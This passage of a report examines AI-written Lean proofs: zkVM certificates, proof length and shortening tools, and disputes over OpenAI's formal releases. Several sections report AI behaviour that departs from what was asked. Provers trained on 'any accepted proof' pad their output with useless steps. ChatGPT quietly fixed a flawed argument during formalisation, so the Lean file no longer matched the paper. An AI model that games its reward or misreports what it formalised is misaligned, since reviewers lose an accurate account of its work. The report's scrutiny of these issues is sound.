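In principle, verification time does not depend on the length of the Lean proof. It still varies by a factor of 170 in the table, presumably because the verifier also has to process the statement and the axioms and definitions that come with it.

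Laufer and colleagues then tried to generate certificates for 1,000 theorems from Lean's standard library and 1,000 from mathlib, on a machine with 64 gigabytes of memory and a limit of 30 minutes per theorem. They succeeded with 57.9% of the standard library theorems and 14.1% of the mathlib theorems. No successful certificate took more than about 4.5 minutes to generate, because setup took most of the allotted time. More than half of the mathlib attempts ran out of memory, and about a fifth of the mathlib theorems used quotient types, which zkPi doesn't support.

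Many proofs were too large because zkPi certified each theorem from first principles, including every library lemma it used, whereas Lean's kernel checks each lemma only once. Automation also made proofs larger. A proof of one small fact about true and false values took 4,060 inferences with Lean's simplifier and 741 without it.

### Running a Lean checker inside a zkVM

Newer projects avoid designing a SNARK around Lean's logic. They use a zkVM, a system that can certify the run of any ordinary program. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *microLean and macroLean*, put the Lean checker nanoda into a zkVM called SP1, which gave them support for all of Lean. For the theorem that n + m = m + n, they report:

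| | Generating | Checking | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lean, no certificate | none | 2.6 milliseconds | 61 KB |
| Certificate before the last step | 2.0 minutes | 135 milliseconds | 5.6 MB |
| Final certificate | 16 minutes | 276 milliseconds | 4 KB |

The last step produces a SNARK showing that the longer certificate is valid. This step shrinks the certificate and hides the Lean proof, and the computation it takes does not grow with the size of the proof.

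The final certificate takes about 100 times as long to check as the proof itself, so it saves the receiver time only on larger proofs. Starknet's *Overview of zkVM and Proof Systems* gives some evidence that checking time would stay low as proofs grow. In its benchmark, SP1 took between 83 and 108 milliseconds to verify a certificate as the size of the computation grew 128-fold. The last doubling in size raised the time to generate the certificate by 73%.

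A project called *Ix* aims for a certificate of about one kilobyte that takes less than 100 milliseconds to check, even for all of mathlib. Its developers note that one common kind of SNARK takes 256 bytes. They describe the software as pre-alpha and warn against using it for any purpose.

### When a certificate saves work

Babai and colleagues wrote that the untrusted machines would have to work only "a little harder". In practice they have to work much harder. Before the last step, Wang and colleagues' certificates took between about 10,000 and 46,000 times as long to generate as Lean needed to check the proofs. At those ratios, certifying all of mathlib, which nanoda checks in 16 minutes, would take one such machine roughly 4 to 17 months. (This is a crude estimate from three tiny theorems, and many machines can share the work.)

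Let t be the time an ordinary check takes, v the time to check the certificate, and r × t the time to generate it. The certificate reduces the total amount of computation when the number of receivers is greater than

```
r × t / (t − v)
```

If t is much larger than v, this is approximately r, so between 10,000 and 46,000 receivers would have to check the same proof. If t is smaller than v, no number of receivers is enough.

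Sometimes the computation left to the person checking a proof matters more than the total. OpenAI's library was too large to compile on a laptop with 8 gigabytes of memory, but a certificate would let such a laptop confirm the whole library in a fraction of a second. Certificates would also suit a blockchain, where many computers repeat the same check. Someone with a powerful computer would still have to build every formal proof, run a checker over the whole library, and then generate the certificate. A person who checks one AI-written proof on an ordinary computer would do better to run Lean.

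### What the receiver has to trust

A certificate from a zkVM shows that a particular program accepted some input. If the program has a bug, the certificate can be valid even though the claim is false. Google had published a zkVM certificate for an efficient quantum circuit. In April 2026 the security company Trail of Bits exploited bugs in Google's program to certify a better circuit that it did not have (*We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis*, 2026). The episode did not affect Google's scientific claims, and Google has fixed the program.

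For Lean, the program is the proof checker nanoda, so any false proof that nanoda accepts could also receive a certificate. A suspicious user who has the original proof can run a second checker, but one who has only the certificate has to rely on whoever holds the proof to certify it again with another program.

Formal proofs can reduce this risk. The Ix project includes a checker with a machine-checked theorem that the libraries it accepts contain no contradiction. The theorem does not cover the part that runs inside the zkVM. *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (2026) describes AI systems that write Lean proofs about the components of zkVMs, where a single bug could undermine every certificate.

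The receiver must also check which statement and axioms the certificate covers. Wang and colleagues' certificates identify the theorem by a fingerprint, so the receiver must compute the fingerprint of the intended statement and compare the two. Even if they match, the statement may not express what the receiver wanted to know.

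## How long AI-written proofs are, and what shortening them does to checking time

Most people who check an AI-written Lean proof start from its source file, so they have to wait for elaboration as well as for the kernel. Developers of AI provers also tend to publish the length of the source. Several systems now rewrite proofs to shorten the source, but this doesn't always make them quicker to check.

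### Published lengths

Goedel-Prover-V2 and Seed-Prover are language models specialised for writing Lean proofs. In *ProofOptimizer*, Gu, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) counted the tokens in these models' proofs of problems from miniF2F (high-school competitions), PutnamBench (the Putnam competition for university students) and the 2025 IMO. The table lists these counts alongside figures for the larger projects from earlier sections.

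| Proofs | What the figure counts | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Goedel-Prover-V2, 194 miniF2F problems | tokens per proof | mean 334, median 167, longest 2,980 |
| Goedel-Prover-V2, 75 PutnamBench problems | tokens per proof | mean 1,468, median 1,179, longest 5,420 |
| Seed-Prover, four IMO problems | tokens per proof | 8,658 to 36,478 |
| The longest of those four | lines | 4,357 |
| EasyProver, theorems about Rust programs | lines per proof file | median 104, longest 1,167 |
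| CPython in Lean | lines in the whole project | 613,318 |
| OpenAI's library | lines in 524 projects | 26 million |
| Claude's Rocq proofs about 123 libraries | lines in total | 180 million |

The IMO proof with 4,357 lines is 16 times as long as its counterpart in ordinary mathematical language, counted in characters.

Gu and colleagues count a name such as `Nat.le_trans` as one token and ignore comments and line breaks. Papers on provers often use "tokens" to mean the fragments of text that a language model generates. Li, Song and colleagues (2025) report in *ECONPROVER* that the prover DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B generates about 443 of these per attempt when it writes a proof directly, and 4,488 when it reasons first. Thirty-two attempts with reasoning come to about 144,000 tokens, but checking the finished proof doesn't involve the reasoning or the failed attempts.

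The Goedel-Prover-V2 figures also leave out some long proofs. They cover only problems the prover solved, and where it found several proofs of a problem, Gu and colleagues used the shortest.

### Harder theorems and wasted steps

The figures for 2026 are far larger than those for 2025, but they mostly count whole projects. OpenAI's library is large because it contains many theorems. In Aryal's sample, the library's proofs were about as long as those in human research projects.

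One reason proofs can be longer is that harder theorems need longer arguments. Goedel-Prover-V2's proofs are on average 4.4 times as long on PutnamBench as on miniF2F, and since the prover is the same, the difference presumably comes from the problems.

The other possible reason is that developers often train provers by rewarding any proof that Lean accepts, so useless steps don't reduce the reward. Gu and colleagues attribute the length of AI-written proofs to this, as do Lu, Kong and colleagues (2026) in *Lean Refactor*. The explanation is plausible, but neither group tested it. Researchers could do so by training the same prover twice, once with a penalty for length and once without, and comparing the resulting proofs of the same theorems.

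Shortening a proof shows that some of it was unnecessary, but not why it was there. Lean Refactor, Lu and colleagues' system, shortened AI-written competition proofs by 70% to 88% on average. It also shortened human-written proofs from four research projects by 20% to 34%, so AI training can't be the only cause of unnecessary length. The gap may not be entirely due to who wrote the proofs. The research proofs cite 35 to 41 lemmas each on average, compared with 3 for the competition proofs in miniF2F and 11 for those in PutnamBench. Lu and colleagues point out that this makes the research proofs harder to rewrite.

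These reductions are much larger than the 10% and 20% that Aryal calculated for OpenAI's library and Gauss's sphere-packing proofs. But Aryal measured proof terms and kept each argument the same, while a shortening system edits the source and can replace the whole argument.

The published figures can't be used to estimate how fast AI-written proofs are getting longer, because they differ in theorems, units of length and selection methods. An estimate would require successive provers to prove the same theorems, with length measured in the same unit.

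### Long proofs that fail

*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026) tested models on proofs in small formal languages, much simpler than Lean. Correct proofs tended to be shorter than incorrect ones, except with GPT-5 and o3, whose correct proofs were longer on average than their proofs overall. The longest incorrect proof from Gemini 2.5 had 2,045 lines, although the benchmark's problems should need only a few pages.

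Difficult problems need longer proofs and also lead to more failures, which would link length with errors even if length didn't cause them.

Models also produce excessively long output in Lean. Klingner, Bladek and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of LLMs for Mathematical Formalization in Lean*, gave each model up to 16,384 tokens per attempt. Nemotron 3 Super, Qwen 3.5 and DeepSeek 3.2 often returned nothing that Lean could run, partly because they exceeded this limit, though most of the theorems didn't need that many tokens.

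The average length of successful proofs can understate the work of checking every attempt. A length limit would save some of that work but would also reject a few correct long proofs.

### ProofOptimizer

ImProver (2024), an early system for rewriting Lean proofs, prompts a general-purpose model such as GPT-4o and shows it what remains to be proved after each step. According to Gu and colleagues, ImProver can shorten proofs written by people but does badly on the long proofs that trained provers write. In their test, GPT-4o shortened PutnamBench proofs by 18% on average when they kept the best of 32 attempts, and by 16% when they also showed it the remaining goals, as ImProver does.

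Gu and colleagues instead trained a small, 7-billion-parameter model to shorten proofs. Training data was scarce because few proofs exist in both a long and a short version. They started with 145,000 proofs by Goedel-Prover-V2 and used their model to generate four shorter versions of each. Lean rejected the invalid ones. The shortest valid version became a training example if it was at least 20% shorter than the original. The next round started from the shortened proofs.

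To shorten a new proof, ProofOptimizer first deletes commands that have no effect, which shortens it by 7% to 9%. The model then writes 64 candidates, and the next round starts from the shortest valid one. Gu and colleagues ran six such rounds, followed by two with 1,024 candidates each.

| | miniF2F | PutnamBench |
|---|---|---|
| Mean tokens before | 334 | 1,468 |
| Mean tokens after | 75 | 811 |
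| Mean reduction per proof | 87.9% | 57.2% |
| Reduction in total tokens | 78% | 45% |
| Proofs over 10% faster | 114 of 194 | 50 of 75 |
| Proofs over 50% faster | 56 of 194 | 22 of 75 |

The reduction in total tokens is smaller than the mean reduction per proof because the longest proofs were the hardest to shorten.

Most proofs compiled faster after shortening. In one case, the original tried 448 values of a variable one at a time, while the new proof was a single call to the arithmetic tactic `omega`. The compile time fell from 2.5 seconds to 0.5.

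Other shortened proofs took much longer to check. One theorem states that if two positive whole numbers m and n have greatest common divisor 8 and least common multiple 112, then m + n is at least 72. Both versions of the proof assume that the sum is smaller, so that m and n are each at most 71. The original uses a quick arithmetic check to rule out 69 of the 71 values of m, and tests values of n only for the other two. The shortened proof omits this check and tests all 5,041 pairs. Compile time rose from 4.9 seconds to 74.6.

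In another example, the shortened proof writes out all 98 terms of a sum instead of reasoning about the sum, and the checking time rose from 0.9 to 10.8 seconds.

Gu and colleagues then repeated the eight rounds with the same model, but each time kept the valid candidate with the fewest heartbeats instead of the shortest. On miniF2F, no proof was now slower than its original, 138 were over 10% faster and 81 were over 50% faster. The proofs averaged 96 tokens, compared with 75 when the shortest were kept. On PutnamBench the averages were 904 and 811. A user who cares about checking time can therefore choose candidates for speed without making proofs much longer, even with a model trained only to shorten them.

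### The IMO proofs

Seed-Prover's IMO proofs show that length and checking time can be only loosely related. ProofOptimizer shortened each proof's lemmas one at a time, without changing their statements.

| Problem | Tokens before | Tokens after | Change in tokens | Change in compile time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36,478 | 20,506 | −44% | −2% |
| 3 | 16,377 | 7,907 | −52% | −2% |
| 4 | 29,147 | 14,531 | −50% | −20% |
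| 5 | 8,658 | 4,002 | −54% | −45% |

Shortening removed about half the tokens from each of the four proofs, but the reduction in compile time ranged from almost nothing to almost half. The original proof of problem 3 was nearly twice as long as that of problem 5 but compiled in about two thirds of the time.

Shortening took about 3,000 hours on a high-end GPU for each problem. For problem 4, it saved about 91 seconds per compilation, so recovering the time spent would take about 118,000 compilations, even counting a GPU hour as equal to an hour on an ordinary processor. The saving in checking time alone could hardly justify this for a single competition proof.

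### Lean Refactor

Lu and colleagues found only a weak correlation between the length of a proof and its compile time. A competition problem shows how the two can come apart. It gives three equations for natural numbers a, b, c and d, along with their product:

```
ab + a + b = 524
bc + b + c = 146
cd + c + d = 104
```

The goal is to show that a − d = 10. A proof of a few lines observes that b is at most 525 and has Lean try each value, running some of its most expensive commands on hundreds of cases. Another proof, of more than 130 lines, first adds 1 to both sides of each equation and factors:

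```
(a + 1)(b + 1) = 525
(b + 1)(c + 1) = 147
(c + 1)(d + 1) = 105
```

Now b + 1 divides both 525 and 147, so it divides 21, which leaves only four possible values. The longer proof compiles more than 20 times as fast.

Lean Refactor uses an existing language model, which was Gemini 3 Flash in most tests. Lu and colleagues collected more than 200,000 pairs of long and short proofs and extracted 9,237 rewriting strategies from them. They recorded how much each strategy typically changed compile time. The ordinary version looks up the strategies most relevant to the proof and passes them to the model. A second version starts from a larger set of relevant strategies and ranks them by how much compile time they save.

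The ordinary version shortened miniF2F proofs by 88% and PutnamBench proofs by 70%, compared with 88% and 57% for ProofOptimizer. (The two systems used different models and amounts of computation, so this isn't a comparison of methods alone.) The effects on compile time were less consistent:

| | miniF2F: mean relative change | miniF2F: mean seconds saved | PutnamBench: mean relative change | PutnamBench: mean seconds saved |
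|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofOptimizer, aiming for length | +13% | 0.97 | −21% | 8.16 |
| Lean Refactor without strategies | −27% | 3.02 | −36% | 7.05 |
| Lean Refactor, relevant strategies | +104% | 1.46 | −37% | 8.97 |
| Lean Refactor, ranked by time saved | −30% | 3.14 | −43% | 10.01 |

In the third row, the average miniF2F proof seems to take twice as long as before, but also to save 1.46 seconds.

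### How both averages can be right

Suppose shortening reduces one proof's compile time from 10 seconds to 5 and raises another's from 1 second to 3. The relative changes are −50% and +200%, so the mean relative change is +75%. But the changes in seconds are −5 and +2, so compile time falls by a mean of 1.5 seconds.

The average percentage change in checking time gives every proof equal weight, however quick it was to check originally. A speed-up can count for at most −100%, while a slowdown has no limit, so a few large slowdowns can outweigh many speed-ups. Lu and colleagues report that this happened on miniF2F. The average change in seconds depends mainly on the proofs that took longest to check originally.

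The figure in seconds is more useful for someone who compiles the whole collection, since the two proofs together now take 8 seconds instead of 11. Neither average helps much in setting a time limit for each proof, which requires knowing how many proofs became very slow and by how much.

Ranking strategies by time saved fixed the problem on miniF2F, with a mean change of −30%, but leaving out the strategies altogether worked almost as well, at −27%. The main benefit there came from avoiding strategies that make proofs short but slow to check. Ranking made more of a difference on PutnamBench, where the mean change was −43% with ranking and −36% without the strategies.

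### Shortening research proofs

Lu and colleagues could not time individual proofs in the research projects reliably, because Lean compiles each one as part of a large project. They counted heartbeats instead. The two columns on the right give the mean relative change:

| Project | Reduction in length, ordinary version | Heartbeats, ordinary version | Heartbeats, ranked by time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
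| Analysis (companion to a textbook) | 34% | +14% | −3% |
| Fermat's Last Theorem | 24% | −3% | −11% |
| Polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa conjecture | 20% | −3% | −10% |
| PhysLean (physics) | 28% | +22% | −7% |

The ordinary version shortened proofs most in the two projects where heartbeats rose. A few proofs again account for much of this, because the ordinary version reduced mean heartbeats in all four projects.

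Lu and colleagues found that shortened proofs more often cited fewer lemmas than the originals, not more. This matters because a short source could also hide work by citing more lemmas. On miniF2F, 51% of the shortened proofs cited fewer lemmas and 6% cited more. On PutnamBench, the figures were 64% and 15%.

Anyone who keeps proofs as source files also has to recompile them when Lean and mathlib change, and some will fail and need repair. Shortened proofs failed less often than the originals in one collection and more often in another. Of 194 miniF2F proofs that compiled in one version of Lean, 140 of the originals still compiled ten versions later, compared with 166 of the versions shortened by Lean Refactor. On PutnamBench, 52 of the 75 originals still compiled, compared with 43 of the shortened proofs.

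### Par for the Proof

The Lean Refactor Arena, a 2026 competition, scores rewritten proofs on length, heartbeats and whether they compile in other versions of Lean. Each part has equal weight. For each problem, the score is

```
S  =  (100 (1 − L/L0)  +  100 (1 − H/H0)  +  C) / 3
```

where L0 and H0 are the original proof's tokens and heartbeats, L and H are those of the new proof, and C is the percentage of the other listed versions in which it compiles. An unchanged proof that compiles in all of them scores 33. If a single command replaces a long proof but triples its heartbeats, the score is about 0.

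Rao, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Par for the Proof*, describe an entry that spent at most $3 on AI models for each of the 60 problems. OpenAI's gpt-6.1-sol proposed new proofs, and Lean measured every candidate. A new candidate replaced the current best only if it had a higher score. The results were:

| | Before | After | Reduction in total | Mean reduction per proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
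| Tokens | 85,453 | 11,356 | 87% | 80% |
| Thousands of heartbeats (kHB) | 7.44 million | 0.58 million | 92% | 83% |

One PutnamBench proof accounted for 43% of the original heartbeats, and its count fell from 3.2 million kHB to about 12,000 kHB. Without that proof, the total would still have fallen by 86%.

On its ten PutnamBench problems, the entry removed 97% of the tokens, compared with 45% for ProofOptimizer on its 75. The samples are different, and both systems reduced a proof that 22/7 − π equals a certain integral from about 1,100 tokens to 76. Still, the gap suggests that many of ProofOptimizer's proofs could have been much shorter. Rao and colleagues' proofs may not be the shortest possible either, since the mean reduction in length rose from 78.9% to 80.5% when a cheaper service let them try nearly twice as many candidates for the same money.

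### What one token is worth

Under this scoring rule, removing one token gains as many points as saving H0/L0 heartbeats. This ratio ranges from 1.5 to 16,013 kHB per token across the 60 problems, with a median of 29. The lowest ratio comes from a 2,879-token proof that takes 4,191 kHB to check, and the highest from a 4-token proof that takes 64,051 kHB. The first proof is 720 times as long as the second but takes about a fifteenth of the heartbeats.

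The same pattern appears across the whole set, but it is weaker. In Rao and colleagues' results, the ten longest original proofs have a median of about 3,250 tokens and 74,000 kHB, and the ten shortest have a median of about 200 tokens and 46,000 kHB. The long proofs are about 17 times as long but take only 1.6 times as many heartbeats to check. Three of the ten short proofs consist almost entirely of computation, and without them the heartbeat ratio rises to about 3.5, still far below the length ratio.

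The three computational proofs have 4 to 12 tokens and use `decide +kernel`. Rewriting the source hardly helps here because nearly all the cost is in the kernel:

| Original tokens | New tokens | Original kHB | New kHB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 64,051 | 64,051 |
| 12 | 6 | 74,041 | 74,071 |
| 12 | 6 | 79,108 | 94,924 |

The system found no improvement on the first proof. The third proof is now half as long and takes 20% more heartbeats to check, but it still scores higher than the original because length and heartbeats count equally.

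A longer proof sometimes takes less computation to check. Lean's simplifier, `simp`, searches a large collection of lemmas for ones that apply. An author can instead list the lemmas it needs, much as an LRAT file lists the clauses that justify a step. In one of Rao and colleagues' examples, listing them added 8 tokens to a 224-token proof and reduced the computation needed to check it from 5,037 kHB to 3,913 kHB.

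The largest savings came from finding a different argument. One PutnamBench problem is about a family of subsets of an n-element set. Any two members of the family overlap, and no subset outside the family overlaps every member. The goal is to show that the family has 2^(n−1) members. The original proof takes 294 lines and 1,754 tokens. Mathlib has a theorem about such families, and a proof that cites it takes 27 tokens. Checking this proof takes 797 kHB, not counting the library theorem's own proof, compared with about 134,000 kHB for the original.

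Small edits achieve much less. Rao and colleagues also wrote a program that deletes unnecessary steps and tries cheaper commands without using a language model. On one theorem, it cut the proof from 313 tokens to 189 and the checking time from 5,179 kHB to 3,188. The language model found a different proof of the same theorem that had 34 tokens and took 402 kHB to check.

### Compile time and kernel time

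None of the three studies measured the kernel's time separately. Their compile times cover everything Lean does with a proof's source after loading the libraries, and their heartbeat counts cover the same work for a single theorem. Both measures include the kernel's check, but elaboration makes up the larger part for most proofs, as it does in Ullrich's breakdown of the mathlib build.

The reductions in compile time therefore matter mainly to people who compile the source, such as library maintainers or developers who test many attempts by an AI system. Someone who receives a finished proof term and runs only a kernel on it may not benefit. Suppose a proof takes 10 seconds to compile, including 0.4 seconds in the kernel, and a shorter version takes 5 seconds, including 0.8 seconds in the kernel. The shorter version compiles in half the time, but the kernel takes twice as long to check it.

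These numbers are invented, but Gu and colleagues attribute the slow proof about a sum of 98 numbers to very large proof terms. A better argument, however, probably reduces both quantities. Measuring the effect would require exporting the proof terms before and after shortening and running the same independent checker on both.

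## What people still have to read

A kernel confirms that a proof establishes a formal statement. It can't tell whether the statement and its definitions express what the author meant, so a person has to read them. Take this example:

```
def IsPrime (p : Nat) : Prop := ∀ d, d ∣ p → d = 1 ∨ d = p

theorem has_prime_divisor (n : Nat) : ∃ p, IsPrime p ∧ p ∣ n
```

The theorem seems to state that every natural number has a prime divisor, which is false for 1. Lean still accepts a one-line proof because the definition of "prime" mistakenly includes 1, which divides every number.

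Experts make subtler mistakes. *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (Kallel and El Louadi, 2026) describes one from Thomas Hales's work on the Kepler conjecture, which is about how densely equal balls can fill space. Hales showed that the density inside a sphere of radius r is at most π/√18 + c/r, where the constant c depends on the arrangement of the balls. The intended statement uses a single c for all arrangements. The two versions differ only in whether "for every arrangement" comes before or after "there is a c".

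### The ten-proofs release

In August 2026 OpenAI published AI-written solutions to ten open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science, with Lean proofs of all of them. The proofs have no gaps and use only Lean's three standard axioms, and the release includes settings for rechecking them with a second kernel. OpenAI also put the statements in twelve separate files, so readers don't have to search for them among the proofs.

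Kallel and El Louadi measured 20.6 megabytes of proofs and 55.6 kilobytes of statements, a ratio of 379 to 1. However, the statement files contain 218 definitions of their own, for only 38 theorem statements. Three of the files show the range:

| Statement | Size of file | Local definitions |
|---|---|---|
| A non-sofic group exists | 1,117 bytes | 3 |
| Connes's rigidity conjecture is false | 7,483 bytes | 22 |
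| The closest vector problem is hard | 10,839 bytes | 40 |

These local definitions take more work to check than their length suggests. Many people have used mathlib's definitions and proved theorems about them, which tends to expose mistakes. A local definition has no such history, so the reader has to compare it, and any other local definitions it relies on, with the standard notions. For example, the file on the closest vector problem defines its own Turing machines and its own version of NP, and a mistake in either could change what "hard" means.

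Kallel and El Louadi recommend using library definitions wherever they exist. They don't report how many of the 218 definitions had a library equivalent. Mathlib doesn't cover all of research mathematics, so some local definitions were probably unavoidable.

Kallel and El Louadi argue that a machine cannot do this reading, even in principle. To compare a formal statement with an informal question, a program would first need a formal version of the question, and someone would then have to judge whether that version was right. Their argument rules out a proof that a formal statement is faithful to the question, but machines can still supply evidence. An author could prove in Lean that a local definition is equivalent to a library one, or that it gives the right answer in familiar cases. Either proof would leave less for the reader to judge.

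OpenAI's records describe the release as "agent-reviewed". Kallel and El Louadi take this to mean that no human expert checked the statements, though they acknowledge that the label doesn't prove it.

### The Connes counterexample

Every group has an associated algebra of operators, called its von Neumann algebra, and different groups can have the same one. Around 1980 Alain Connes conjectured that a countable group shares its algebra with no other group if every element except the identity has infinitely many conjugates and the group has Kazhdan's property (T). Property (T) roughly means that if the group acts on a Hilbert space and almost fixes some vectors, it exactly fixes a nonzero vector.

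OpenAI's release includes a 37,000-line Lean file that disproves the conjecture. Within about a day, J. L. Nielsen posted a paper rejecting the result. In a Chinese news article, 梦晨 (2026) explains that Nielsen traced the construction through the code and concluded that one of the groups has neither property. Nielsen says the lemmas about conjugates concern a related object and may not cover every element of the group. According to the paper's abstract, quoted in a post by theHigherGeometer (2026), Nielsen also formalised the objections in Lean, with no errors or gaps.

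Lean had therefore accepted files from both sides. Unless Lean has a bug, at least one file does not mean what its author claimed. Kallel and El Louadi found that OpenAI's statement includes the condition on conjugates and defines it in the standard way. They still argue that reading the statement can't settle the dispute, which is about whether the lemmas apply to OpenAI's groups. That seems wrong, because if the definition is right, the kernel has already confirmed that the groups satisfy the condition, and a lemma about some other object could not have completed the proof.

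People also have to read the other definitions. Lean sorts types into levels called universes, and OpenAI's definition of property (T) covers only Hilbert spaces in the same universe as the group. Kallel and El Louadi leave open whether this matters. It doesn't matter for countable groups, because any counterexample in a larger space contains one in a space generated by countably many vectors, and every universe has a copy of that space. The argument is short, but finding it requires knowing both Lean and this area of mathematics.

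A mathematician at OpenAI publicly rebutted the critique, and other commentators pointed out an apparent error in its group theory. At the end of August, Kallel and El Louadi still considered the dispute unresolved and knew of no specialist who had read the 223-line statement and reported what it meant.

Other evidence supports OpenAI. *ICC property (T) groups without W\*-superrigidity* (Zhou, 2026) gives a different counterexample, found independently with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and describes OpenAI's groups as having both properties. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, November 2026) lists OpenAI's disproof among the year's results. The only complaint Liu mentions is from researchers in the field, who had suggested that key ideas came from their unpublished work. The conjecture is false, and Nielsen's objection appears to be mistaken.

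### The Navier-Stokes paper and its Lean files

In September 2026 OpenAI released a proof that solutions of the Navier-Stokes equations can blow up in finite time. It consists of a paper and about 230,000 lines of Lean code. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) reports that the paper and the Lean code don't match.

Their simplest example is the paper's Lemma 8.6, which concerns a function F and the function N⁻¹F obtained by solving an equation for it. The paper bounds the first m derivatives of N⁻¹F using the first m + 4 derivatives of F. The closest theorem in the Lean files needs m + 5.

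The Lean version is weaker, but the paper's reasoning seems sound too. F is a sum of waves. Taking m derivatives multiplies a wave of frequency k by about k^m, and solving the equation multiplies it by at most about k. If F has m + 4 bounded derivatives, the wave's original size is at most about k^−(m+4). The product is then at most about k^−3, and the sum of such terms over a two-dimensional grid of frequencies is finite. Using one more derivative gives k^−4, whose sum is also finite. F has derivatives of every order, so requiring one more makes no difference here.

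In the other main example, the argument changes as well. The paper bounds an integral in terms of the size of w, the difference between two solutions. The Lean bound also depends on how fast w varies in space, because the Lean proof avoids a theorem the paper cites.

Bastounis and colleagues accept that Lean shows the theorem is correct, but they object that it doesn't show the paper's argument is correct. An AI system that formalises a paper typically revises its Lean file until Lean accepts it, and Lean doesn't check whether the file follows the paper. In one experiment, they gave ChatGPT an incorrect proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1. The proof factors the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is wrong and gives −1 at x = 0. Asked to write this argument in Lean, ChatGPT returned a valid proof with the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1).

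They also argue that resolving ambiguities in mathematical text is, in general, harder than the halting problem. This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't show that any particular paper is hard to translate.

In a news report for El-Balad.com, Reed (2026) quotes Hansen as saying that the group does not claim the written proof is wrong, or that it is right. OpenAI describes its repository as containing formalisations of "the results presented in" the paper, which is accurate if "results" means the main theorems, but not if it includes every lemma. On 8 October, Reed still considered it an open question whether OpenAI would revise the files or defend them. In November, Liu described the result as disputed, but said the disagreement was about the formal statement of the theorem, whereas the mismatches are in lemmas.

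People also dispute whether OpenAI solved the right problem. Its theorem concerns a fluid under an external force, which Liu says makes the problem much easier and less interesting. Howlett, in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, writes that the proof seems to qualify for the million-dollar prize, but only through a controversial loophole. A faithful formal statement can't settle this, because the disagreement is over which question mathematicians meant to ask.

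A Lean proof may also cover only part of what a paper claims. In December 2026 OpenAI released six papers on exotic four-spheres, spaces with the topology of a four-dimensional sphere but a different smooth structure. According to GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026), Lean accepted a proof of one counterexample to the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, but the papers claim there are infinitely many.

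### Reading for understanding

A reader with a Lean proof needs to examine only the statement and definitions to trust that the theorem is true. But readers who want to learn why it is true, or to use the proof's ideas elsewhere, have to follow the argument, so its length matters to them.

The disagreement over unread proofs is older than Lean. Appel and Haken's 1976 proof of the four-colour theorem relied on a computer to check a huge number of cases, and mathematicians argued for years about whether a proof that nobody can survey counts as one. In 1979 De Millo, Lipton and Perlis argued that a theorem becomes reliable through a social process, in which people read it, doubt it, simplify it, teach it and use it. They concluded that formal proofs about programs could not earn the same trust, because these proofs were so long and tedious that nobody would put them through that process.

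Proof assistants answer much of this objection. A kernel applies the same checks to every line of a long proof, and people can scrutinize the kernel itself, which is small and checks everyone's proofs. But as Kallel and El Louadi point out, people who read a proof line by line also tend to notice when its statement makes no sense. When a machine checks the lines, someone has to examine the statement separately. Knowing that a kernel accepted a proof also doesn't help anyone simplify, teach or extend the argument.

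Mathematicians checked an AI result from May 2026 the older way, by reading the proof. In 1946 Paul Erdős had asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart, and mathematicians expected the answer to grow only slightly faster than n. An OpenAI model found arrangements with many more pairs, exceeding n by a factor that is a power of n. On the day of the announcement, a group of mathematicians including Noga Alon and W. T. Gowers published a shorter version that they had checked themselves. (Kallel and El Louadi name five authors, while Liu counts nine.) The group traced the main ideas to earlier work in number theory, and one member, Will Sawin, later worked out an explicit constant for the bound.

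Kallel and El Louadi contrast this quick acceptance with the dispute over Connes's conjecture. The comparison involves only two results and is less direct than it looks, because the mathematicians presumably saw the argument before the announcement. Still, Sawin's improvement shows that people can build on an argument once they understand it.

A good explanation can be far shorter than a formal proof. Zhou explains the idea behind OpenAI's Connes counterexample in a few paragraphs. Each group combines an abelian group D with another group H that acts on it. The combined group's von Neumann algebra depends only on a measure space derived from D and on how H acts on that space, so different choices of D can produce the same algebra. In OpenAI's basic pair, H has no elements of finite order except the identity, and only one of the two choices of D contains elements of order four, so the combined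 groups are not isomorphic.

A mathematician can learn from this short account where to look for other counterexamples, although it doesn't prove that the groups have property (T). The 37,000 lines of Lean contain that proof, but extracting the idea from them would take much longer.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 is an extreme case. Liu reports that it was published as about 17 million lines of Lean with a short explanatory note, not as a conventional paper. The hypothesis itself takes only a few lines to state because Mathlib already defines the zeta function. But reading the proof at ten seconds a line, for 2,000 hours a year, would take about 24 years.

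### Reading time and proof length

Kallel and El Louadi guess that the right reader could get through the 223-line Connes statement in an afternoon, but that certifying its definitions would take days. Bastounis and colleagues call their comparison of paper and code "highly time consuming" but don't say how many hours it took. When they pointed ChatGPT to each of the two passages, it described the mismatch in just over three minutes, but they still had to check its answers.

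The amount reviewers have to read is growing quickly. OpenAI said each result in the August release cost under $2,000 in computing. In October it released 722 manuscripts, about half of them unverified. Within days, it had withdrawn three for a sign error and revised fourteen. If each manuscript took three days to read, one specialist would need about nine working years to read them all.

AI systems can do some of this reading. Liu reports that OSVerify, a program that looks for errors in written proofs, found mistakes in all 11 OpenAI preprints it examined. Liu helped develop OSVerify, and the report doesn't show how serious the mistakes were.

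The studies of shortening tools in the previous section reported length and compile time, and Aryal measured the size of proof terms. None of these figures shows whether a person would understand a shorter proof more quickly.

A shorter proof can be harder to learn from. In the competition problem about ab + a + b = 524, only the longer proof shows why b has so few possible values. Stating an intermediate claim that is used only once makes a proof longer, but it can help a reader see where the argument is going.
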